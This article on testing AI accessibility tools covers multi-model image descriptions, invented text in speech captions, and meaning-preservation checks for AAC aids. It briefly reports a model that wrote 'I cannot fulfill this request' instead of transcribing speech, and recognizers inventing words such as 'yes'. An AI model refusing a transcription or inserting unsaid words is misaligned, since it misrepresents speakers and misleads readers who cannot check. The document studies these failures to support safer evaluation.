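2. The system sends both to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three times each. Repeating the request is useful because a model chooses its words partly at random and may answer differently each time.
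3. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, splits the nine descriptions into single claims, such as "the table has a marble top".
4. It groups the claims that concern the same thing. "Red shirt" and "crimson top" count as agreement, while "red" and "orange" count as a conflict.
5. It combines the groups into one description, with "or" between conflicting claims. The user can choose to hear how many descriptions support each version. In one example, a tabletop is marble in five descriptions, glass in three and wood in one.
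6. It shortens the result to a summary of what the models agree on, where they disagree and what only one of them mentions.

Fifteen blind people tested the system on nine pictures the team had chosen because they were difficult, such as a blurry medicine bottle and a complicated map. Each person got a single description for three pictures, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the combined description and summary for the remaining three. They had up to four minutes per picture to point out anything unreliable.

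| Result | One description | List of nine | Combined description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False claims correctly flagged, all participants | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| False alarms, all participants | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

With the combined version, participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims as they did with a single description. False alarms made up a smaller share of what they flagged, so they were not simply doubting everything. But nine descriptions contain more errors than one, and Chen and colleagues counted the errors participants found without measuring the share they missed. The 4.9-fold increase therefore probably overstates how much better participants became at catching errors.

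The drop in perceived reliability was reasonable for such difficult pictures. We can't tell from the study whether people would also lose confidence in good descriptions of easy ones.

When people had only one description, they relied on poor clues. They mostly flagged missing details and cautious phrases such as "appears to be". One participant considered the description of a bar chart very reliable because it contained no "perhaps", although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors.

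Eleven of the 15 participants liked the summary best, and 13 found the full list too much to take in, since a screen reader reads it from beginning to end. Nine descriptions would be too many for an everyday object such as a can of soup, but when participants could choose their own pictures, most picked ones where a mistake would matter, including health information, stock prices and the path of a tornado.

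### Why agreement is weak evidence

Three models can agree on a wrong answer because their errors are not always independent. Suppose they read 100 medicine labels. In 10 of the photos, glare hides part of a number, and all three misread it in the same way. On the other 90, each model is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, and their wrong answers differ.

Each model then gets 19 labels wrong. All three agree on about 76, and 10 of those shared answers, or 13 percent, are wrong. A user who knew that each model was wrong 19 percent of the time, and assumed that their errors were independent, would expect at most about 1 percent of the shared answers to be wrong. Agreement lowers the error rate from 19 percent to 13, which is a much smaller improvement than that user would expect.

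In Chen and colleagues' tests, all nine descriptions came from the same photo, so glare could have affected every one. A photo from a different angle could reveal an error that another model would repeat if given the same photo. The team lists varying the image as an option for such systems, but the prototype varied only the models, the wording of the question and the number of attempts.

In *Beyond Alternative Text*, Dall'Acqua and Kortemeyer (2026) propose that institutions, not blind readers, should prepare and check descriptions of scientific figures. In their prototype, a large model describes each figure once, and a small model on the reader's laptop uses the stored descriptions to answer questions. The software checks that the stored files match each other, but Dall'Acqua and Kortemeyer point out that all of the files could contain the same wrong value.

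A sighted employee could compare that value with the figure before publication, so this division of labor makes sense for textbooks and research papers, but it can't help someone read a pill bottle at home. In the first tests, the small models gave some wrong or incomplete answers even when they had the right evidence. No blind readers have tried the prototype.

### How a recognizer fills a silence

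Captions can contain whole sentences that nobody said. Whisper, a speech recognizer that OpenAI released in 2022, predicts each piece of a transcript from the sound and the words it has already written. During a pause, the sound carries almost no information about words, so the model relies mostly on which words are likely to come next. Once it has written "thank", it is likely to write "you", even if nobody has spoken.

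In a 2024 study, Koenecke and colleagues ran Whisper on recordings from AphasiaBank, a research collection of speech by people with aphasia. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), they found invented text in about 1 percent of the transcripts. About 38 percent of those cases, or roughly 4 in every 1,000 transcripts, included something potentially harmful or misleading. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) notes that the invented text can be violent or sexual.

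Transcripts of recordings with long pauses contained more invented text. This puts people with aphasia at particular risk, because the recognizer may insert words they didn't say when they pause to find a word. *AphaVoice* (2026) cites measurements in which silence made up 50 to 61 percent of aphasic speech, depending on the type of aphasia, compared with 21 percent for healthy speakers.

*CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a modified version of Whisper that produced no harmful invented text on the recordings where Koenecke and colleagues had found it, although it got stuck repeating text on 10 of them. Deleting every word with an estimated length under 50 milliseconds removed the repetition. *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024) reports that the standard large-v3 version of Whisper had a word error rate of 38.4 percent for people with aphasia. The worst results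 came from long passages of invented text and from speech that the model had treated as silence.

### Where recognizers stand in 2026

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that people still download Whisper about 4.6 million times a month, eight times as often as its nearest open rival. In the paper's tests, Whisper invented text for 61.9 percent of silent recordings, compared with 2.4 percent for the best version after further training. On recordings of real sounds without a voice, the same training reduced the rate only from 99.9 to 47.8 percent.

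Reducing the number of words a speech recognizer invents can also make it delete real speech. The model that invented the least in Zolkepli's tests also removed 58 percent of repeated speech, so it would be a poor choice for someone who often repeats words while trying to finish a sentence. To address this, Zolkepli collected 40,891 phrases that recognizers tend to invent and generated recordings in which a voice says them. The model then learns to write "thank you" when the words are spoken and to leave them out when they aren't.

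Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, reduced invented text without retraining the whole model. They adjusted Whisper's internal signals as it ran, which cut the rate of invented text for large-v3 on audio without speech from 86.9 to 27.3 percent. The percentages differ between studies because each used different recordings.

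Newer recognizers have the same problem. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and a FunASR model wrote text for 25 to 29 percent of recordings that contained only noise. A model trained to recognize when the sound was unclear wrote text for 4.5 percent of them.

Speech recognizers are easy to test on silence and noise because any text they produce is wrong. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recognizers on real speech. Annotators listened to 3,611 clips from earnings calls and marked the words in the transcripts that matched nothing in the sound. Depending on the recognizer, 21 to 44 percent of the transcripts contained at least one invented word. Everyday rates should be much lower, because the team had picked clips on which the recognizers disagreed.

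Many of the invented words were small. All seven recognizers invented "okay" and "yeah", and six invented "yes". An invented "yes" after a doctor's question could make a patient's hesitation look like consent. Because the recognizers invented some of the same words, a second recognizer may be a poor check on the first. This overlap doesn't show how often two recognizers invent the same word at the same moment, and the researchers would have tended to exclude those cases by choosing clips with disagreement.

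Caption readers would benefit from a warning when captions contain invented text, but current detectors are not good enough to rely on. The best detector that Barański and colleagues tried on Whisper caught 58.5 percent of the transcripts with invented text, and only 54 percent of its warnings were correct. Two language models did worse, even though they could compare Whisper's transcripts with correct ones, which a deaf reader would not have.

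These tests on silence, noise and business calls don't measure how often a current system attributes invented words to someone with aphasia. Koenecke and colleagues' 1 percent figure comes from an older system and shouldn't be quoted as today's rate.

### One caption, two people misrepresented

A wrong caption misleads the reader and misrepresents the speaker. One person in the foundation's survey saw captions that attributed a racial slur to a coworker who had not said it. The reader was distressed, and the coworker could have lost a friend or faced a complaint without knowing why. The reader may not be able to hear the original, and the speaker often can't see the caption, so neither can discover the error alone.

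The model's own words can also end up in the transcript. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* reports that Gemma-4-12B sometimes treated a spoken command as a request to itself and wrote "I cannot fulfill this request" instead of a transcript. When the researchers added clinical information about the speaker, these refusals rose from 2.4 to about 24 percent of recordings. If a caption app displayed such a reply, a deaf reader could think the speaker was refusing to help.

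Showing the captions to both people would let the speaker object to errors, although a speaker with aphasia may have trouble reading them. The app could also hold back text that coincides with a pause until the audio supports it. One deaf or hard-of-hearing respondent to the survey was willing to wait longer for a better transcript. When a caption is shocking, or someone is about to act on it, the reader can ask a short question such as "Did you say yes?"

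Another respondent called AI captions "horrible at transcribing speech that is generated by some AAC devices." An AAC user might spend a minute getting a message right, only for speech recognition to introduce errors into the captions a deaf friend reads. The device already has the exact text, so it could send that straight to the friend's screen.

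## Testing whether the meaning survived

To test whether an aid keeps a user's meaning, the tester must compare its output with the message the user intended, and must know that message independently of the model. A full test has six steps.

1. Collect messages whose intended meaning the tester knows, including unusual ones.
2. Produce the input that the user's access method would really deliver, errors included.
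3. Run the aid on that input, several times for each message.
4. Judge whether each suggestion kept the meaning, and count dangerous changes separately.
5. Test with people who will use the aid, to learn how many wrong suggestions they catch and at what cost.
6. Follow daily use for several weeks.

Developers can do the first four steps without users and easily repeat them whenever the model changes. But those steps show only what the aid proposes, not what reaches the partner.

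### Collecting messages and realistic input

The simplest way to know what people mean is to give them phrases to copy. Frisch and colleagues note that copying makes errors easy to count but differs from putting one's own thoughts into text, and T15's home ratings were far below his copying scores. Alternatively, users can write their own messages with suggestions turned off, then enter them again with suggestions on. At 10 words a minute, 50 eight-word messages take 40 minutes to write the first time, so it makes sense to collect them over several days.

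Ordinary messages are easy for a language model, so Frisch and colleagues recommend adding phrases with rare words and asking people to compose text they expect the system to get wrong, such as names, acronyms and passwords. The test should also include messages with opposite meanings in pairs. If it includes "I can't eat nuts" but not "I can eat nuts", a model that always writes the negative version will pass.

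The choice of input can make a test much easier than real use. When Lacosse and colleagues tested abbreviations, they kept only remarks of two to seven words from their collection of real conversations and removed slang and grammatical errors. They reduced most words to a correct first letter but gave the model ten common words in full, including "not". Their results are useful for comparing kinds of context, but not for estimating how often a typing slip would remove "not" from the user's message.

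*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) lists the errors found in real input. People typing hit neighboring keys and swap, drop or double letters. Speech transcripts contain fillers, words mistaken for others that sound alike, and misplaced word boundaries, and speech software increasingly rewrites what the person said before passing it on. A test of a speech-driven aid should therefore start from a recording, because a clean transcript hides any changes the software made. For typing, the best source is a log of the user's own keypresses, since people tend to repeat the same slips.

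A model's output is partly random, so one run per message isn't enough. If a model reverses the meaning of a particular message one time in ten, a single run will miss the error 90 percent of the time and ten runs will miss it 35 percent of the time. Al-Tamimi and colleagues ran each of their 12 smaller models ten times on every exchange.

### What the usual measures miss

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
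|---|---|---|
| Words per minute | Words produced in a given time | Whether the user meant them. Leaving errors uncorrected raises the score |
| Keystroke savings | Keypresses avoided, compared with typing every character | Time spent reading suggestions, and whether the accepted text was right |
| Word error rate | Words replaced, dropped or added, as a share of the intended words | Which words matter, and whether different words mean the same |
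| Embedding similarity | How close two sentences are when a model represents each as a list of numbers | Small edits that change the meaning |

If a user means "I don't feel good", the output "I feel good" reverses the meaning but drops only one word in four, a word error rate of 25 percent. "I'm not feeling well" keeps the meaning but changes all four words, so its error rate is 100 percent. Errors with the same rate can also differ in seriousness. *Assessing ASR Model Quality on Disordered Speech using BERTScore* (2022) gives two examples in which a recognizer got one word in four wrong. Speech-language pathologists graded the loss of "please" from "Come right back please" as 0, and "I have a head" in place of "I have a headache" as 2.

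Embedding similarity is supposed to solve this problem by comparing meanings. A model turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that acts like a direction in space. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

similarity(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

Two vectors that point the same way score 1. But sentences that share a topic and most of their words tend to have vectors that point in similar directions, even if the sentences contradict each other. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", which get a high score.

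Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a software check meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. The check flagged a rewrite when its similarity to the original fell below 0.60, and it caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One of them turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. A stricter cutoff would hardly have helped, because the harmful rewrites scored between 0.83 and almost 1, and the faithful ones between 0.87 and 0.99. The check was worst at spotting changed quantities and weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should".

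These were small sets of written instructions, not messages from AAC users. Some of the other embedding models Frias tried distinguished reversals from paraphrases fairly well when both shared the same amount of wording with the original. In practice, though, a reversal usually keeps most of the original words while a paraphrase replaces them, so a fixed cutoff tends to favor the reversal.

### GPT-4o and 180 people with aphasia

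Adikari and colleagues used embedding similarity as their main measure in the largest of the aphasia tests covered here, which had 1,982 utterances. These came from the part of each AphasiaBank interview in which a speech pathologist asks open questions about the stroke and recovery. The team put a placeholder in place of each word that annotators had marked as wrong. GPT-4o then rewrote the utterance, using five worked examples of each type of error and the last six turns of the conversation. The team compared each rewrite with the annotators' version of what the speaker had meant.

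The average similarity was 80.00 percent, compared with 77.45 percent for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. These percentages are average scores multiplied by 100, not the share of sentences that kept their meaning.

| Type of aphasia | Average similarity | Average severity score (lower is more severe) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduction | 0.888 | 66.6 |
| Anomic | 0.860 | 87.6 |
| Broca's | 0.819 | 61.6 |
| Wernicke's | 0.816 | 54.3 |
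| Global | 0.747 | 24.5 |

The score was lowest for global aphasia, which severely affects both speaking and understanding. The people who got the least accurate suggestions would therefore have had the most trouble noticing the errors. Severity had a correlation of 0.31 with similarity, so it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. People with conduction aphasia had more severe impairments on average than people with anomic aphasia but got better results, possibly because they produced few words whose intended meaning was unclear.

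Adikari and colleagues point out the weakness of their measure themselves, with these examples.

| Annotators' version | Model's version | Similarity | Clinical verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm ready to eat | I'm ready to eat | 0.92 | Correct |
| I feel tired now | I feel fine now | 0.89 | Misrepresents intent |
| I don't feel good | I feel good | 0.88 | Negation reversed |
| He kicked the ball again | He hit the ball again | 0.87 | Acceptable paraphrase |
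| I want to go to school | I love to go to school | 0.86 | Ambiguous |

Any cutoff that accepts the harmless sentence about the ball also accepts the two that misreport how someone feels. The exact numbers are doubtful, because the correct version scores 0.92 even though it is identical, as printed, to the annotators' version, and identical sentences should score 1. But Frias found the same overlap in a separate test, so the case against the measure doesn't depend on this table.

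Adikari and colleagues use the conversation history to reduce such misreadings. This is sensible, but an average similarity score can't show whether it worked, because reversing a sentence's meaning lowers the score so little.

### Who decides what the speaker meant

Two speech pathologists also rated 40 of GPT-4o's sentences from 1 to 5. Their average ratings for keeping the meaning were close, at 4.17 and 3.90, but they often disagreed about individual sentences. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.30 for meaning, 0.31 for correctness and 0.33 for grammar. Adikari and colleagues call this agreement "moderate" in one place and "fair" in another, and "fair" is the usual label for values this low.

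Kappa may make the disagreement look worse than it was, because its basic form treats ratings of 4 and 5 as just as far apart as ratings of 1 and 5. Even so, if two experts can't agree on which sentences kept the meaning, an average rating of 4 is little help in deciding whether a particular sentence was safe.

A more specific question may help. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (*WER is Unaware*, 2025) showed two clinicians 298 remarks by patients, each next to a speech recognizer's faulty transcript. The clinicians judged whether the error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition and, if so, whether the clinical impact was minimal or significant. They agreed on 79 percent of the remarks, with a kappa of 0.54, and most disagreements were between no change and minimal impact. They then met to settle the rest.

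The order in which raters see the sentences also matters, because someone who already knows that the speaker said "headache" may think that "I have a head" is clear enough. In *Assessing ASR Model Quality on Disordered Speech using BERTScore*, the pathologists read the recognizer's output first and guessed its meaning before they saw the correct text. This put them in the position of a communication partner, who never sees the correct text. Their kappa was 0.64, although kappas from different scales and materials aren't strictly comparable.

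The reference text can itself be a guess, and better agreement between raters would not fix that. Adikari and colleagues' annotators worked out the intended words from transcripts and left a gap where they couldn't. One speaker ended with "so" and a word nobody could identify, and the reference ends at "so". A model that drops the speaker's last thought matches this reference perfectly. For R-SPEAK, Al-Tamimi and colleagues had eight models interpret each utterance and used the output they judged best as the reference, which would be wrong if all eight had misunderstood the speaker.

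The speaker is a better authority on what they meant, even if they can't produce the sentence. As in a message-passing test, a tester can give them something definite to communicate, such as a picture. For spontaneous speech, the tester can check one detail at a time, then reverse the question later to catch people who tend to say yes. Some meanings will stay unclear, so test results should list separately the messages the speaker confirmed, those someone else inferred and those nobody could determine.

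### Intent, effort and additions

A single score for meaning can also hide the work a suggestion creates. *Assistive Prompt Mediation*, the 2026 benchmark of more than 40,000 prompts, covers eight languages and four kinds of input difficulty. It separately checks whether the rewritten text keeps the user's intent, takes less effort to read or fix, and avoids details the user didn't supply.

An invented example shows why the separation is useful. Suppose a user types "cant com fri".

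| Model's version | Keeps intent | Easy to check | Adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| I can't come on Friday. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| With regard to Friday, it will not be possible for me to come. | Yes | No | Yes |
| I can't come on Friday because I'm ill. | Yes | Yes | No |
| I can come on Friday. | No | Yes | Yes |

Counting the "yes" answers would give the last three versions the same total, even though one is just long-winded and another would lead the friend to expect a visitor. Developers can see what to fix if the scores are reported separately. The long version needs a length limit, and the one with the invented illness needs a rule against unsupported facts.

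The models that lengthened messages or added assumptions would have looked reliable in a test of intent alone. However, the benchmark uses prompts to a language model, and a friend may interpret a message differently. The benchmark also estimates the user's effort from the text, so a buyer still needs to measure how long a particular person takes to check a message.

### Language models as graders

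People can't read tens of thousands of outputs, so researchers increasingly have another language model compare each output with the intended message. Ellis and colleagues built such a grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. Software repeatedly revised the grader's instructions based on its mistakes on 218 of the labeled remarks, penalizing missed significant errors most heavily. On 50 new remarks, the grader matched the clinicians' final labels 90 percent of the time. Each clinician's separate labels had matched the final ones 94 percent of the time for one and 80 percent for the other.

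That is impressive, but with 50 cases the margin of error is wide, from 82 to 96 percent. The grader was also trained on the same two clinicians' labels, on the same kinds of conversation, so it might do worse on messages from AAC users.

Results elsewhere are weaker. In *WAXAL* (2026), a study of speech recognition in African languages, a language model's scores for meaning correlated at 0.71 with human scores on 99 samples in Akan and Amharic. This leaves about half of the variation in the human scores unexplained, though the study treats it as strong agreement. A grader like this may be good enough to compare two systems on average, but not to approve an individual message about medication.

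Graders can also be inconsistent. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SITAR*, cite research showing that scores change with the wording of the grading instructions and from one run to the next. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) describes a grader designed to reduce this problem. The grader gives only a yes or no answer on whether the intent survived. It receives the texts in both orders, and the software combines its answers from several rounds.

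Even a good grader gives a poor count of rare errors. Suppose 10 of 1,000 messages contain a dangerous error, and the grader finds 9 of them but also flags 5 percent of the other 990. It will flag about 59 messages, nearly six times the true number of errors. But a person could read those 59 in a few minutes and find the 9 real errors, so a language model is useful for choosing which messages people should read. The tester should also read a random sample of the unflagged messages to see what the grader misses.

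### Counting dangerous errors separately

An average similarity score can rank the more dangerous of two aids higher. Suppose one aid slightly rephrases every message without changing the meaning, and each message scores 0.90. A second aid gets 95 messages out of 100 exactly right, but the other 5 give the partner the opposite of what the user meant and still score 0.88 each. The second aid's average is 0.994, well above the first aid's 0.90.

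Lu and colleagues designed SITAR, a measure for ordinary speech recognition, to prevent this within a single transcript. They sort errors into those that affect only the wording, those that change how a listener takes the message but not the outcome, and those that change the outcome, such as "depart at fifteen" becoming "depart at fifty". The most serious error sets the base score, from 0 to 2, and the number of errors adds less than a third of a point, so small errors can't outweigh a serious one, however many there are. But if a developer averages the scores of thousands of transcripts, the average again hides the serious errors.

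The safer method is to define critical errors before the test and report how many occurred. For a communication aid, these could include a reversed negation, a changed dose or time, a wrong name in a request for help, and an invented symptom or consent. Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, proposes having clinicians agree on such a list and making it a condition of release, with "non-compensatory safety gates", meaning that good results elsewhere can't make up for a critical failure. In Hussein's hypothetical example, missing a warning sign could block the release of a Somali-language system that follows up patients after surgery, despite a good average. Nobody has tested the proposal yet.

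One objection to a strict rule is that it would keep all of these aids off the market, because every model makes some critical errors. Users would then go back to slower methods, and some symptoms would go unmentioned because they took too long to type. A fairer rule would apply the condition to each use of the aid separately, so that a product that fails on doses could still suggest jokes. The condition should cover both the suggestions and the messages that reach the partner after any confirmation step.

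### How many messages are enough

A system that makes no critical errors in a test may still make them in use. If the true rate of critical errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent messages is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper confidence limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5 percent, which is about 3/*n*. For 300 messages, the limit is about 1 percent, so someone who sends 100 messages a day could still have about one critical error a day.

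| Messages tested, with no critical errors | Upper limit on the error rate | What the limit allows at 100 messages a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 percent | One a day |
| 2,100 | 0.14 percent | One a week |
| 9,000 | 0.033 percent | One a month |
| 110,000 | 0.0027 percent | One a year |

The true rate may be much lower than the limit, but the test can't show that it is. If the tester finds one critical error in 300 messages, the limit rises to about 1.6 percent.

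The calculation also assumes that the messages are independent and resemble what the user will write. Thirty messages with ten sets of typing errors each don't count as 300 independent messages, because the model may handle all ten versions of a message in the same way. If the model is replaced, the test has to be repeated.

A tester can learn more from the same amount of work by concentrating on risky messages. Suppose 10 of a person's 100 daily messages contain a negation, a number or another detail that could cause harm if changed. If the aid makes no critical errors in 300 such messages, the limit of 1 percent applies to those 10 daily messages, which allows one critical error every ten days instead of the one a day allowed when it applies to all 100. The test still needs some ordinary messages, because a model can add a dangerous detail to a harmless one.

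### Testing with users

A tester can estimate how many wrong suggestions a user catches by planting some. The user agrees in advance to receive some wrong suggestions, and the messages go only to the tester. If the user catches 18 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of the catch rate is 90 percent, but the true rate could be as low as 72 percent. Suppose the user sends 100 messages a day with an aid that gets 1 suggestion in 100 critically wrong. At a 90 percent catch rate, one of these errors would be spoken about every ten days, and at 72 percent, one every three or four days. People also look harder when they expect errors, so the catch rate in daily life is likely to be lower than in the test.

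Frisch and colleagues propose several other measures for user studies. Users would rate how well the final text matched what they meant. Researchers would record corrections and note when users accepted a suggestion because it was close enough and when they felt they had to edit it. Someone who tires quickly may be well served by an aid that often produces acceptable near misses, but would be worn out by one that often forces edits.

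User ratings can miss cases where the model influenced what people decided to say, because someone who has adopted a suggested opinion will rate the message as faithful. In part of the test, users should therefore use a keyword or a picture to record the main point of their message before they see any suggestions.

Frisch and colleagues also suggest measuring whether the message achieved its purpose. For example, the user could ask a partner to fetch the small blue cup from a table with six cups. This avoids arguments about wording, but a partner can also succeed by guessing or by following the user's gaze. The tester should also keep the message text, so that a lucky guess doesn't hide a wrong message.

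They recommend measuring effort by counting physical actions, such as switch presses, and using a workload questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index. To assess conversation, they suggest measuring how long the user takes to get a turn and interviewing conversation partners. They have not yet tried these proposals with AAC users. For tests without users, they also suggest embedding similarity and language-model graders. The evidence is better for graders than for embedding similarity, provided that people check a sample of the results.

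### Following daily use

Frisch and colleagues suggest that users later review their own logs and rate how accurate the messages were and how much control they had. Reviewing everything would take too long, so an aid could show the user five randomly chosen messages each evening, along with any they had retracted. Random selection can turn up errors the user missed, whereas relying on memory would mostly turn up errors they had already noticed. The user should be able to remove private messages before anyone else sees the log.

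A diary can record events missing from the log, such as a message the user gave up on or a partner who answered the wrong question. If the supplier changes the model during the trial, the results from before and after the change should stay separate.

### A short protocol for a clinician or buyer

A clinic can check whether a product suits a particular person, but it can't test thousands of messages. If it tests thirty and finds no critical errors, the true rate of critical errors could still be as high as about 10 percent, so the supplier has to provide the larger test.

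1. Ask the supplier which model the aid uses and its date, how many messages the supplier tested, how many critical errors occurred, and who judged them. Ask whether people with the same access method and similar reading ability took part.
2. Agree with the user on the errors that would be unacceptable, such as a wrong allergy or a wrong name in an emergency.
3. Over several days, collect 30 of the user's own messages with suggestions off. Include at least ten with a negation, number or name, and a few unusual wishes.
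4. Have the user enter them again with suggestions on. Record the time, the number of actions, and the critical errors both in the suggestions and in the final messages.
5. Plant 20 wrong suggestions among correct ones. If the aid has no test mode, show or read the sentences to the user. Record how many errors the user notices, and separately how many they can fix.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with new messages late in the day, or after an hour of use. Stop if the user wants to.
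7. Repeat them once more with a partner waiting for an answer and a time limit that the user finds realistic. If the user gets faster but catches fewer errors, the extra speed isn't a benefit.
8. If a critical error gets through, turn suggestions off for that kind of message or add a confirmation, and test again.
9. Review a sample of real messages with the user after two weeks, and repeat the risky messages from step 3 after every model update.
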